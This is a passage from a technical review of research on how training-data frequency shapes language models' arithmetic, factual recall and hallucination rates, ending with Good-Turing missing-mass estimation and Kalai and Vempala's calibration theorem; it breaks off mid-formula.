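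Razeghi and colleagues said they were not making a causal claim and warned that confounders might remain. Their best evidence that number size alone doesn't explain the results is that GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when the first number was 24 than when it was 23, which is less common. But the two numbers aren't perfectly matched, because multiples of 24 also appear in the tables for 6, 8 and 12, whereas 23 is prime.

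*Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of models with versions saved throughout training. It repeated the arithmetic test on these versions, using counts of how often each number had appeared in training up to that point. Accuracy correlated with frequency only in the larger models. It is hard to separate the effects of frequency and difficulty by following one number through training. The number's difficulty stays the same as its count grows, but the counts of all other numbers and the model's general skill grow too.

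*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) came closer to separating the effects of size and frequency, using counting instead of multiplication. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to count the items in lists of 1 to 100 words or characters. Accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number was in web text (between 0.74 and 0.88) than with its size (between 0.57 and 0.81). They then selected numbers at least twice as common as their neighbors one or two places away, and compared accuracy on lists of those lengths and the neighboring lengths. The two groups were matched for average size, but both models were still much more accurate when the correct answer was the common number.

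This comparison rules out size as an explanation, but not guessing. A model that fails to count the items and guesses "30" will be right if the list has 30 items and wrong if it has 29. McCoy and colleagues consider such guessing part of the effect. They argue that the less certain a model is of the calculation, the more it relies on how probable an answer is as text. *Benford's Curse* supports a similar account for digits. It tested six open models and found that they favored small digits, which are also more common in the corpus.

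Razeghi and colleagues mainly found an effect of common operands, which guessing explains less easily than an effect of common answers. When McCoy and colleagues varied the items being counted (letters against emojis, or common words against rare ones), accuracy was sometimes higher for the common items and sometimes for the rare ones, and most of the differences were small. Counting may be a poor guide to the effect of operands, though, because the length of a list doesn't depend on whether the model knows the symbols in it, while multiplication depends on the values of the operands.

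The difficulty of a multiplication problem is also hard to measure. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) measured accuracy at each position of the answer and found that models got the first and last digits right more often than the middle ones, whatever the size of the training set. The middle digits combine the most partial products, so their lower accuracy seems to come from the difficulty of the calculation rather than the rarity of the numbers. Controlling only for the size of the operands would miss this effect.

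Other measures mix difficulty and frequency. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines a test that alters the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. To check whether large numbers explain poor results, it adds up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. It uses this measure because longer numbers split into more tokens and larger numbers should be rarer in training data. If models do worse on questions with high totals, either the extra tokens or the rarity could be responsible.

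A tokenizer may break a rare number, like a rare name, into more pieces than a common one of the same length. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists this as a confound alongside frequency, citing Singh and Strouse (2024), who found that a frontier model's arithmetic accuracy depended on how the tokenizer divided numbers.

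In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues kept the calculations the same and changed only how the numbers were written. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when the numbers were written as digits, 39% as lowercase words, and 17% as words with alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). The difference between digits and lowercase words was not statistically significant, but alternating capitals clearly reduced accuracy. Something about the unfamiliar text must have caused that drop, though the experiment can't separate the effect of rare spelling from that of awkward tokenization.

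### Common and rare versions of one task

In other experiments in *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues varied the task instead of the numbers. They compared tasks that need nearly the same steps but where one is much more common in web text. For example, a shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 appears over 100 times as often as a shift of 12, because online forums use it to hide spoilers and jokes. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common.

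The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five such pairs.

| Task | Common version | Rare version | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | shift of 1 | shift of 2 | 82% | 2% |
| Encoding into a play language | Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" | an invented version that adds "-uv" | 39% | 13% |
| Forming acronyms | first letters | second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Applying a linear function | (9/5)*x* + 32 | (7/5)*x* + 31 | 33% | 0% |
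| Sorting words | alphabetical order | reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |

The cipher result is hard to explain by difficulty, since GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3, but only 2% on a shift of 2. Reverse alphabetical order is a less convincing case because people also know the alphabet better forwards. The researchers therefore added a comparison using number sorting, where the two orders are about equally common. Web text mentions descending order roughly 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways (80% and 82%).

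The linear functions are the most direct test of arithmetic. The common one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no special use. Both multiply by a one-digit number, divide by five and add a constant, so they should be about equally difficult. When the team changed the inputs so that both functions had the same correct answers, GPT-4 still scored 44% on the common function and 0% on the rare one. GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%.

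GPT-4 may have memorized many temperature conversions. McCoy and colleagues couldn't rule this out, because OpenAI has not released the training text. To make it less likely, they ran another test using only inputs above 500 that were not multiples of ten, which excluded 99.8% of the conversions they found in a sample of web text. Both models did much better when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. But an uninformative extra sentence also helped, so part of the gain came from the wording alone.

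These experiments are better evidence for a frequency effect than the original multiplication results, but they concern a different kind of frequency. They show that the models of 2023 often failed at slightly unfamiliar versions of a familiar procedure. It is still unknown how much of GPT-J's 77.6-point gap came from the frequency of the operands.

### Which tasks track the corpus

McCoy and colleagues included one task with no rule to learn, which was recalling public figures' birthdays. GPT-4 was correct for 99% of the figures mentioned most often in web text and 23% of those mentioned least. If models store arbitrary facts case by case but learn procedures for everything else, corpus counts should predict their answers to trivia questions much better than their answers to mathematical ones.

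Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tested this with the Pythia models on trivia questions, a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, translation, and school mathematics problems. They collected pairs of short phrases with related meanings, one from a question and one from its answer. For each pair, they estimated from the Pile how strongly the question phrase *x* predicts the answer phrase *y*:

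*P*(*y* | *x*) = documents containing both *x* and *y* / occurrences of *x*.

They then checked whether the model ranked the answer phrases in the same order as their counts. A high rank correlation suggests that the model reproduces the statistics of its corpus.

The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, where it was above 0.35 with three-word phrases and increased with model size. For the knowledge questions in MMLU, it was above 0.25 and fell as models grew. There was no significant correlation for translation or school mathematics.

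The mathematics result is much weaker evidence than the trivia result because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and a model that can't do the task hasn't learned a procedure for the test to detect. The researchers had to compare the wording of the models' working with a reference solution instead. On that measure, the larger models did better on problems whose phrases were more common in the Pile. The study counted phrases rather than numbers, so it does not contradict Razeghi and colleagues' findings about numbers.

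Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for each task to resemble the corpus either more or less closely. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo model answered 36.4% of trivia questions correctly with the more corpus-like instructions and 29.8% with the less corpus-like ones. On the mathematics problems, it scored 2.5% and 3.1% respectively. Both differences are in the direction their account predicts, but the one in mathematics is too small to be much evidence for it.

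Frequency may also affect whether a model forms a shared procedure at all. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied this inside two OLMo models and GPT-J, using 24 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. A model represents "Miles Davis" as a list of numbers, called a vector, and computes from it another vector that yields "trumpet". The researchers approximated this computation with a linear formula,

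**o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**,

where **s** is the vector for the musician and **o** the vector for the answer. They estimated *W* and **b** from eight examples of a relation and tested whether the same formula worked for other subjects. Their main measure was how often they could use the formula to edit a subject's vector and make the model give a chosen different answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis.

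Success on this measure correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the training text. The formula worked almost perfectly when this average exceeded about 1,000 for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the one-billion-parameter OLMo model. In the OLMo models, where the team could check saved versions, it made no difference how early in training the relation reached the threshold.

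A formula that works for a whole relation is closer to a rule than to a list of memorized pairs, so these thresholds may be one reason why a model handles common material more systematically. The study covers only factual relations, so the comparison with arithmetic is loose. A model can also answer correctly when the formula fails. The larger OLMo model named the constellations of 84% of stars after five examples, although stars and constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average and the formula worked in 44% of cases.

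Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the formula to estimate how often a model had seen a term. For answer terms, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The method was barely better than a simple baseline at estimating how often a subject and its answer appeared together. That count is the most relevant to rare facts, so the method does not solve the problem of closed corpora.

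### Reasoning models and code

GPT-J and GPT-4 mostly had to answer directly in these tests. Newer reasoning models, which are trained with rewards for correct results, write out intermediate steps first, and some assistants can also run a program. Both changes should weaken the effect of frequency on arithmetic. A model that works in steps can break an unfamiliar multiplication into familiar small ones, and a program's accuracy does not depend on how common a number is.

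The follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on several of the earlier tasks. The gaps between common and rare versions mostly disappeared. On the linear functions, the only arithmetic task in this comparison, o1-preview had similar accuracy on both versions and used almost the same number of tokens for each.

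Part of this improvement was a ceiling effect. When every word started with the letter *i*, which made sorting harder, alphabetical order again produced better results than reverse order. In the shift ciphers, the gap between shifts of 13 and 12 returned when the hidden message was an improbable sentence. Accuracy on ciphers ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable.

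Some differences showed up in the number of tokens used but not in accuracy. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms almost equally well from first letters (100%) and second letters (99.9%), but used far more tokens for the second letters. Extra steps can therefore make up for unfamiliarity, but a test that records only final answers won't show the extra tokens.

Direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 is scarce. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested models that write out their arithmetic and found that accuracy generally fell as the operands got longer. Accuracy did not fall steadily as carries had to pass through more digits, which again shows how hard it is to rank problems by difficulty.

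A drop in accuracy on longer numbers is weak evidence that frequency affects accuracy. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, millions of times the number of tokens in a ten-trillion-token corpus, so nearly every problem of that length is new to the model. A model that solves many of them must be applying some procedure, and how often the complete numbers appear in the corpus cannot explain why it fails on the others.

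Almost no one has tested whether these frequency effects persist in models that run code. McCoy and colleagues suggested adding a component that executes Python to reduce dependence on probability, but they did not try it. A Python interpreter multiplies 23 by 18 as reliably as 24 by 18. The model still has to copy the numbers correctly and choose the right formula, however, and it could get an unusual formula wrong, as GPT-4 did with the rare linear function. A useful test would repeat the 2022 comparison with and without code on a model whose training text is public, using operands matched for size and number of tokens.

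## Training experiments that set how often a fact appears

Researchers have controlled the training text either by changing a real corpus or by inventing facts and choosing how many times the model sees each one. Both kinds of experiment provide evidence that frequency affects how well a model learns a fact. They also show that a model can learn very little from a hundred exposures, depending on how the text words the fact and what else the model is learning.

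### Changing a real corpus

Kandpal and colleagues trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4 and a second on C4 with some documents removed. To choose these documents, they grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents each had (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), drew 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to any of them. This removed about 30% of the corpus. They trained each model for one pass over its text, so the second trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. To allow for that, they looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted.

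The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions with few, where both models did poorly. Kandpal and colleagues concluded that the link between document count and accuracy is probably causal.

The result is good evidence that models answer questions about common facts because of the documents that mention both entities, and not simply because such questions are easy to guess. It is weaker evidence that the number of documents matters. The team deleted all the relevant documents they had found for each question, so they did not test a partial reduction, such as from a thousand documents to a hundred. If the second model did little better than guessing in every group, the drop in each group roughly equals the first model's accuracy, and the larger drops for questions with more documents only repeat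 the original correlation. The experiment could hardly have detected an effect for the rarest facts, because the first model's accuracy on them was already low and 100 questions are too few to reveal a change of a few percentage points.

Retraining is also expensive. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the effect of counts without retraining. They studied 32 models of the BERT type, an older design that fills in blanks in sentences, all trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Their main hypothesis was that a model often fills the blank with the word that most frequently appears in the same sentence as the subject, regardless of what the rest of the sentence says. For example, they give Chicago as the place that appears most often with Barack Obama, so a model that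 worked this way would complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago".

For each subject, the researchers took the two words that appeared with it most often and measured how much more often the model chose the more frequent one. They included sentences for which that word is probably wrong, such as those with "was constructed outside of" in place of "is located in". Being the more frequent word raised the chance that the standard BERT model would choose it by 18.5 percentage points. The average was 17.8 for 25 other BERT models that differed only in their random starting values and data order. A model that always gave the true answer would have scored 0.2, and untrained models scored close to zero.

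The effect exceeded 57 points for capitals and manufacturers but was under 2 points for birthplaces, so the Obama example is not typical. The effect was only 5.8 points for a RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT that relied more on the word that most often accompanies a given phrase.

These estimates are causal only if the researchers have accounted for everything that influences both the counts and the answers, an assumption Elazar and colleagues call strong and untestable. Their adjustment for the size of the counts is also coarse. It puts Paris and France, which appear together in 31,535 sentences, in the same band as Paris and Germany, which appear together in 3,042. The study is more useful for suggesting that a high count can raise accuracy even if the model hasn't learned the relation, since the term that appears most frequently with a subject is often the right answer.

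### Invented biographies

With invented facts, a researcher can set exactly how often each one appears and rule out any other source. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) made up 100,000 people. Each has a unique name and a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the employer determines the city of work. A program turns these details into a six-sentence biography, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

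All these facts except the city of work are arbitrary. The drawback is that the text is far more uniform than web text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same data, defends the method by arguing that small models trained on these biographies store and use facts much as large language models do.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of a group of people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the group. They tested the models on the other half, who had appeared in training only through their biographies. The table shows the results for a model with 124 million parameters.

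| Training text about each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| One biography with its sentences in one random order | 4.4% |
| Five differently worded biographies, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One biography with its sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, sentences in random orders | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person memorized the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. More repetition did not help. A model with 682 million parameters that was trained on each biography 1,350 times still failed to answer most questions.

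To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had seen only one version of each biography, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time until just before the text named it, when accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the whole preceding passage (someone born on this date in this city, who studied at this university) and not to the person's name, so a question that gave only the name provided almost none of the information needed to recall the employer. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled versions of each biography, the classifier could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

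This is a serious problem for document counts, which treat five copies of a press release the same as five independently written articles. It may also help explain a finding by Calderon and colleagues that frontier models can often complete a rare fact in its original passage but fail to recall it when asked a question. That is a guess, because their study did not vary the number of wordings.

The model also fails less often when the training text contains questions. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training instead of leaving them for later, and accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. Web text contains plenty of questions and answers, so the 9.7% figure probably overstates how much a single wording hurts accuracy in practice.

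### Bits per parameter

A model might also fail to recall a fact because it lacks the capacity to store it. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity in bits, using biographies of 10,000 to 20 million people.

The size of a fact in bits depends on how many values it could have had. The biographies allow 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 birth dates, so each date carries log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits. If the model gives the true date a probability of *q*, it has learned

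log₂(67,200) − log₂(1/*q*)

bits about that date. With a probability of one half, it has learned about 15 bits. A model that knows the year and month but has no idea of the day has learned about 11 bits, over two thirds of the total, yet a guess at the full date will be wrong 27 times out of 28. Exact-answer tests can therefore miss a good deal of what a model has stored.

The researchers added up the bits for all people and attributes, including the bits for which names exist, and divided by the number of parameters. They trained GPT-2-style models with one million to half a billion parameters. When the models saw each fact 1,000 times, the best stored slightly over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Network depth and width made little difference. With 100 exposures per fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

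These figures give a rough estimate of how many parameters a model would need to memorize the birthdays of a billion people. A date within a known century is one of about 36,525 days, so specifying it takes log₂(36,525) ≈ 15.2 bits. A billion dates contain 15.2 billion bits, which would take about 7.6 billion parameters to store at 2 bits per parameter, or 15.2 billion at 1 bit. If the people's names were one in a thousand of all possible names, the researchers' formula would add log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits per person for the names, or about 5 billion more parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

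A model of this size is small by current standards, but the exposures would be much harder to provide. A sentence stating a birthday takes roughly a dozen tokens, so showing the model each sentence 1,000 times would take about 12 trillion tokens, around three times the main OLMo 2 corpus. By this estimate, limited capacity alone doesn't explain why a large model fails to recall an obscure birthday.

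Allen-Zhu and Li similarly say that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. That comparison relies on their belief that the 20.5 billion words in those sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is much less certain than the experimental results.

Capacity also appears to grow in proportion to model size for real facts. According to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), Lu and colleagues found a similar linear relationship in 2024 for facts from Wikidata. This can be consistent with Li's finding that accuracy rises only slowly as models grow, because capacity and accuracy are different measures. Under Zipf's law, each additional fact a model stores is rarer than the last, so a test that covers many levels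 of obscurity can show slow, steady gains even if the number of stored facts grows tenfold.

Two findings help apply the estimate to newer models. Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. A version with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters at a time, but after 1,000 exposures an ordinary model's capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times as high. The total number of parameters therefore matters more for storage than the number in use. Compressing each parameter to 8 bits after training had almost no effect on capacity, but compressing it to 4 bits cut capacity by more than half.

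The basic experiments used only useful biographies as training text. In another set, seven eighths of the training text described other invented people. The researchers report the reduced capacity as a ratio to the capacity measured with 100 exposures and no other text, and the table gives those ratios as approximate bits per parameter.

| Exposures to each useful fact | Rest of the training text | Bits per parameter |
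|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 2 |
| 100 | none | 1 |
| 100 | biographies of 100 million other people | 0.05 |
| 300 | the same | 0.33 |
| 600 | the same | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | the same | 0.77 |
| 100 | the same, with a marker before each useful biography | 0.5 |
| 100 | biographies of only 1,000 other people | 1 |

When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the additional text reduced the model's capacity for useful facts twentyfold. The loss came from the variety of facts in that text. When the same amount of text repeated facts about 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did without the text. Adding a marker to the start of each useful biography, like "wikipedia.org" at the top of a web page, recovered much of the loss.

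In these experiments, the facts about the 100 million other people come closest to facts that appear once. Each person appeared 0.05 to 0.2 times on average according to the paper, although the proportions it gives imply about seven times as many appearances. Either way, the models learned almost nothing about them. The capacity measurements don't cover facts with two, five or ten exposures.

### Gains and forgetting during training

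Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how a few exposures to a fact affect a model. They took partly trained OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters and continued training them on the original corpus. At chosen steps, they replaced a little of the normal text with passages about invented things, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 steps apart. The repeated passages were either exact copies or reworded each time.

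The team tracked the probability the model gave to the missing ends of sentences about each passage, rather than asking it questions. Some sentences came directly from the passage, some were paraphrases, and others required the model to combine several statements. This method can detect a small gain long before the model would answer a question correctly.

The probability rose within a few dozen steps of each exposure, then fell again as training continued with other text. The rise was largest for sentences from the passage and smallest for those that combined several statements. Chang and colleagues describe learning a fact as an accumulation of such small gains, each partly lost before the next. They measured the share of the gain that remained *t* steps after its last peak as

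*R*(*t*) = (ℓ_*t* − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the correct ending. For example, if ℓ was −10 before the first exposure, −6 at the peak and −9 some time later, a quarter of the gain would remain.

The gain shrank according to a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. When *R* reaches zero, the model has lost the entire gain. If the next mention comes after that point, its effect can't add to the earlier one, and the model may never be able to recall the fact, even after several mentions. Chang and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for why models recall long-tail facts poorly.

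Ten exposures within 1,000 steps are much closer together than they would typically be in ordinary pretraining. In a run of 500,000 steps, a fact with ten evenly spaced mentions would appear once every 50,000 steps. The experiment measured how fast gains fade over a short period, so applying its results to such long gaps requires extrapolation.

Exact copies produced a larger initial rise than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and the gains were similar by step 2,000. Copies were at less of a disadvantage here than in the biography experiments, perhaps because the OLMo models had already learned from ordinary text how different sentences can express the same fact.

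The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but versions pretrained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens learned new facts about equally well. Chang and colleagues therefore suspect that models with more training data know more facts mainly because the data contains more facts and repeats them more often, rather than because the models become better at learning them. The model forgot more slowly when trained with larger batches, which means it processed more text before each adjustment of its parameters.

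Badhe and colleagues' survey attributes the loss of rare facts partly to "gradient dilution". In this account, a fact's expected influence on the parameters is proportional to its frequency, and updates from more common material may overwrite what the model has learned. Chang and colleagues' results fit this account, but they also show that a single exposure to a new fact need not have a weak effect, since the first exposure to a passage raised the fact's probability more than later ones did. Rare facts are still hard to learn because these gains come too seldom and then fade.

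### Thresholds in mixed training text

Gu and colleagues found that repetition sometimes isn't enough for a model to learn a fact, which suggests that forgetting isn't the only obstacle. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the mixing ratio, the share of the training text made up of biographies. To avoid repeating a single wording, they shuffled the sentences and chose new templates each time a biography appeared.

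A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing from them when they made up 25% or less of its training text. Above 30%, recall rose steadily. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies, recall was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text and reached 80% when they made up 40%. Recall made a similar jump as model size increased while the share of biographies stayed constant.

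The researchers then trained the smaller model 16 times longer at a ratio of 20%, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but recall stayed near zero. The model should have had enough capacity. If these biographies carry about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, all 320,000 contain about 15 million bits, and the model's 70 million parameters could hold 140 million bits at 2 bits each.

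Gu and colleagues explain this by competition for capacity. They treat a fully trained model as one that uses its limited capacity to reduce its average prediction error as much as possible. Suppose that a fact comes up with frequency *f* per token of training text. Storing one bit about it then lowers the average error by *f* bits per token. The alternative is to use that bit of capacity to predict ordinary web text better. If the error on web text includes a term *A*·*M*^(−α) that shrinks as the capacity *M* grows, one more bit lowers the error by about α*A*·*M*^(−α−1). In this simplified version of their argument, the fact is worth storing only if

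*f* > α*A*·*M*^(−α−1).

The threshold depends on how often the fact appears relative to everything else, so training for longer on the same mixture doesn't help. The threshold falls quickly as the model grows. If α were 0.3, a model with ten times the capacity would have a threshold about 20 times lower. The team found the predicted power law between model size and the critical mixing ratio, both for the invented biographies and for facts taken from Wikipedia.

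The theory also implies that deleting facts from the training data can increase the number a model memorizes. If the biographies keep the same share of the text but describe a quarter as many people, each person appears four times as often and may cross the threshold. When Gu and colleagues randomly dropped part of the biographical data, the models memorized significantly more biographies. Adding compact restatements of the facts had a similar effect, because more mentions fit into the same amount of text.

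Models may need a minimum frequency to learn a rule, just as they do for arbitrary facts. In a collection of mathematical web pages, the researchers replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples that calculate the slope between two points. When they mixed this collection with web text, models learned the calculation only above a certain size or mixing ratio. This result supports the suggestion from the work on arithmetic that frequency can affect whether a model forms a general procedure at all.

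The kind of irrelevant text probably explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and Allen-Zhu and Li's, where 1,000 exposures largely made up for training text that was seven-eighths irrelevant. A random biography that appears about once contains almost nothing that helps the model predict other text, while web text is full of patterns in grammar, style and common knowledge that a small model can go on learning for a very long time.

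The sharp jumps also depend on the design of the experiment. All the biographies in a mixture are equally frequent, so they all cross the threshold together. In a real corpus, where facts vary widely in frequency, larger models would learn rarer and rarer facts, and average accuracy would rise gradually. This would fit the S-curves that researchers have found for both model size and popularity. But the theory assumes that a model makes the best possible use of its capacity, and the largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, so we can't use the theory to work out how many mentions a fact needs in a frontier model's training data.

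### Competition from more common facts

A model may also store a rare fact but answer with a more common one that resembles it, which researchers call knowledge overshadowing. GPT-4's wrong answer about *Choke*, which shares its title with a better-known novel, may be an example. Elazar and colleagues' experiment points to the same mechanism, since a model that favors the answer that appears most often with a subject will give it even when a sentence about a less common fact requires a different one.

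Unlike forgetting, overshadowing depends on the competing fact as well as the rare one. Five mentions might be enough for a model to recall facts about a novel with a unique title, but too few if the novel shares its title with a bestseller. Counting the documents relevant to the rare fact can't distinguish these cases.

A survey by Badhe and colleagues describes two ways in which common material might crowd out rare facts. The first comes from the training objective. When a model is uncertain about a rare fact, it can reduce its prediction error by favoring a generic answer. Their example is a model that predicts someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. The second comes from how models represent information. A network represents more features than it has independent directions for, so some features overlap. In the theoretical work the survey discusses, most of the resulting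 interference affects rare features. This mechanism would affect rare facts even when there was no obvious competing answer.

However, the biography experiments suggest that common facts don't always do harm. In Allen-Zhu and Li's work on capacity, filling seven eighths of the text with heavily repeated facts about 1,000 people did not reduce what the model learned about the others. The 1,000 people had different names from the others, so facts about them were not competing answers to the same questions. The result therefore doesn't rule out overshadowing, but it counts against the idea that common facts crowd out rare ones merely by taking up most of the text.

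Common facts can even help a model recall rare ones. In their work on wording, Allen-Zhu and Li gave some invented people, whom they called celebrities, many varied biographies and gave the others only one each. A model trained on both groups answered questions about the second group much better than one trained without that variety in the celebrities' biographies. It had apparently learned from the celebrities to attach facts to a person's name, and did the same for people described in only one wording. Real corpora describe many people in varied ways, so models trained on them probably get the same benefit.

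## The theorem that links facts seen once to false statements

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns facts that a model has never seen, whereas most of the training experiments tested how well a model recalls facts it has seen. For calibrated models, the theorem sets a minimum rate of false statements that depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. The number of these singletons provides an estimate of how much is missing from the training data.

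### Estimating what a corpus has missed

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, explained it using a sample of animals. When only a small number *r* of the *N* animals in the sample belong to a species, *r*/*N* is a poor estimate of that species' share of the population. A species absent from the sample would get an estimate of zero, yet the next animal may well belong to such a species. The probability that it does is the missing mass. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) points out that the same quantity matters for fish in a pond and words in a corpus.

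Suppose that a corpus consists of *n* independent mentions, and that each has probability *p* of conveying a particular fact. The fact is absent from the corpus with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it is absent, it contributes *p* to the missing mass, so summing over all facts gives

expected missing mass = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The fact appears exactly once with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), because its single mention could be any of the *n*. Summing over all facts and dividing by *n* gives

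expected singleton rate = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1).

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − *p* in each term. This factor makes little difference, because it is almost exactly 1 for a rare fact and both terms are close to zero for a common one. Subtracting the first sum from the second leaves Σ *p*²(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), which is the expected total probability of the singletons divided by *n*. That total is at most 1, so the expected singleton rate exceeds the expected missing mass by at most 1/*n*. The Good–Turing estimate therefore uses a corpus's singleton rate to estimate its missing mass.

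This derivation works for any set of frequencies, which is why *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) calls the estimator nonparametric. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) describes the same estimate more intuitively. If we set aside one mention of a fact and the rest of the corpus doesn't contain that fact, the mention would have been new to someone who had read everything else. The singleton rate is the proportion of all mentions that would have been new in this way.

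The toy corpus introduced earlier had about 262,000 singletons in ten million mentions, a singleton rate of 2.6%. The formula for the expected missing mass also gives 2.6%. The facts that never appear make up 24% of the million possible facts but only 2.6% of new mentions, because their average probability is about one in nine million.

Dividing the number of singletons by the number of distinct facts gives a very different number, and it is the wrong calculation for this estimate. The toy corpus contains about 763,000 distinct facts, and 34% of them are singletons. That percentage describes the list of facts in the corpus, while the estimate concerns the next mention.

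In any particular corpus, chance makes the singleton rate and the missing mass differ a little from their expected values. Kalai and Vempala combine known results to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ from each other by at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/*n*). For the toy corpus, this bound is 0.23 percentage points at 99% confidence (δ = 0.01).

The guarantee limits the absolute error but not the relative error. If the true missing mass is 0.001%, an estimate of 0.01% is well within the margin but ten times too high. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can be accurate in relative terms for every distribution. So if a corpus covers nearly all facts of some kind, we can tell from the singletons that the missing mass is small, but not necessarily how small.

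### The setting of the theorem

Kalai and Vempala released their theorem in 2023 and presented it in 2024 at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. They consider a very large but finite set of plausible statements of one kind, such as every possible claim about who ate what, where and when. Some are facts, and the rest are falsehoods. A source, such as the web, produces documents containing facts. The model trains on *n* of these documents and then generates its own documents without a prompt. Its hallucination rate is the probability that a generated document contains a falsehood.

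The simplest version of the theorem has these conditions:

- The training documents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, and each contains at most one statement of the relevant kind.
- The source produces only facts, so the training data contains no errors.
- Falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. The number of facts divided by the number of falsehoods is at most e^(−*s*), so a large *s* means that facts are very sparse among the plausible statements.
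- Given the training data, all the statements absent from it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source.

Kalai and Vempala call the last condition regularity and consider it the most important. It makes the facts arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the training data can help a model tell an unseen fact from a falsehood.

The toy corpus can satisfy all these conditions if someone chooses its million facts at random from just over a trillion plausible statements, then assigns the Zipf frequencies to them in random order. A model trained on this corpus would learn which facts it contains, but would have no information about which of the remaining statements were true.

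### Calibration for a model that generates text

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster who gives the year's average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, even though her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to models that generate statements. Let *p*(*y*) be the frequency of statement *y* in the source and *g*(*y*) the probability that the model generates it. A coarsening of *p* divides the statements into groups and replaces each *p*(*y*) with the average of *p* over its group. A model is calibrated if *g* equals some coarsening of *p*. This means that the statements the model generates with probability *z* have an average frequency of *z* in the source.

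To measure how far a model is from calibration, group the statements to which it gives equal probability and write *p̄*(*y*) for the average of *p* over the group containing *y*. The miscalibration is

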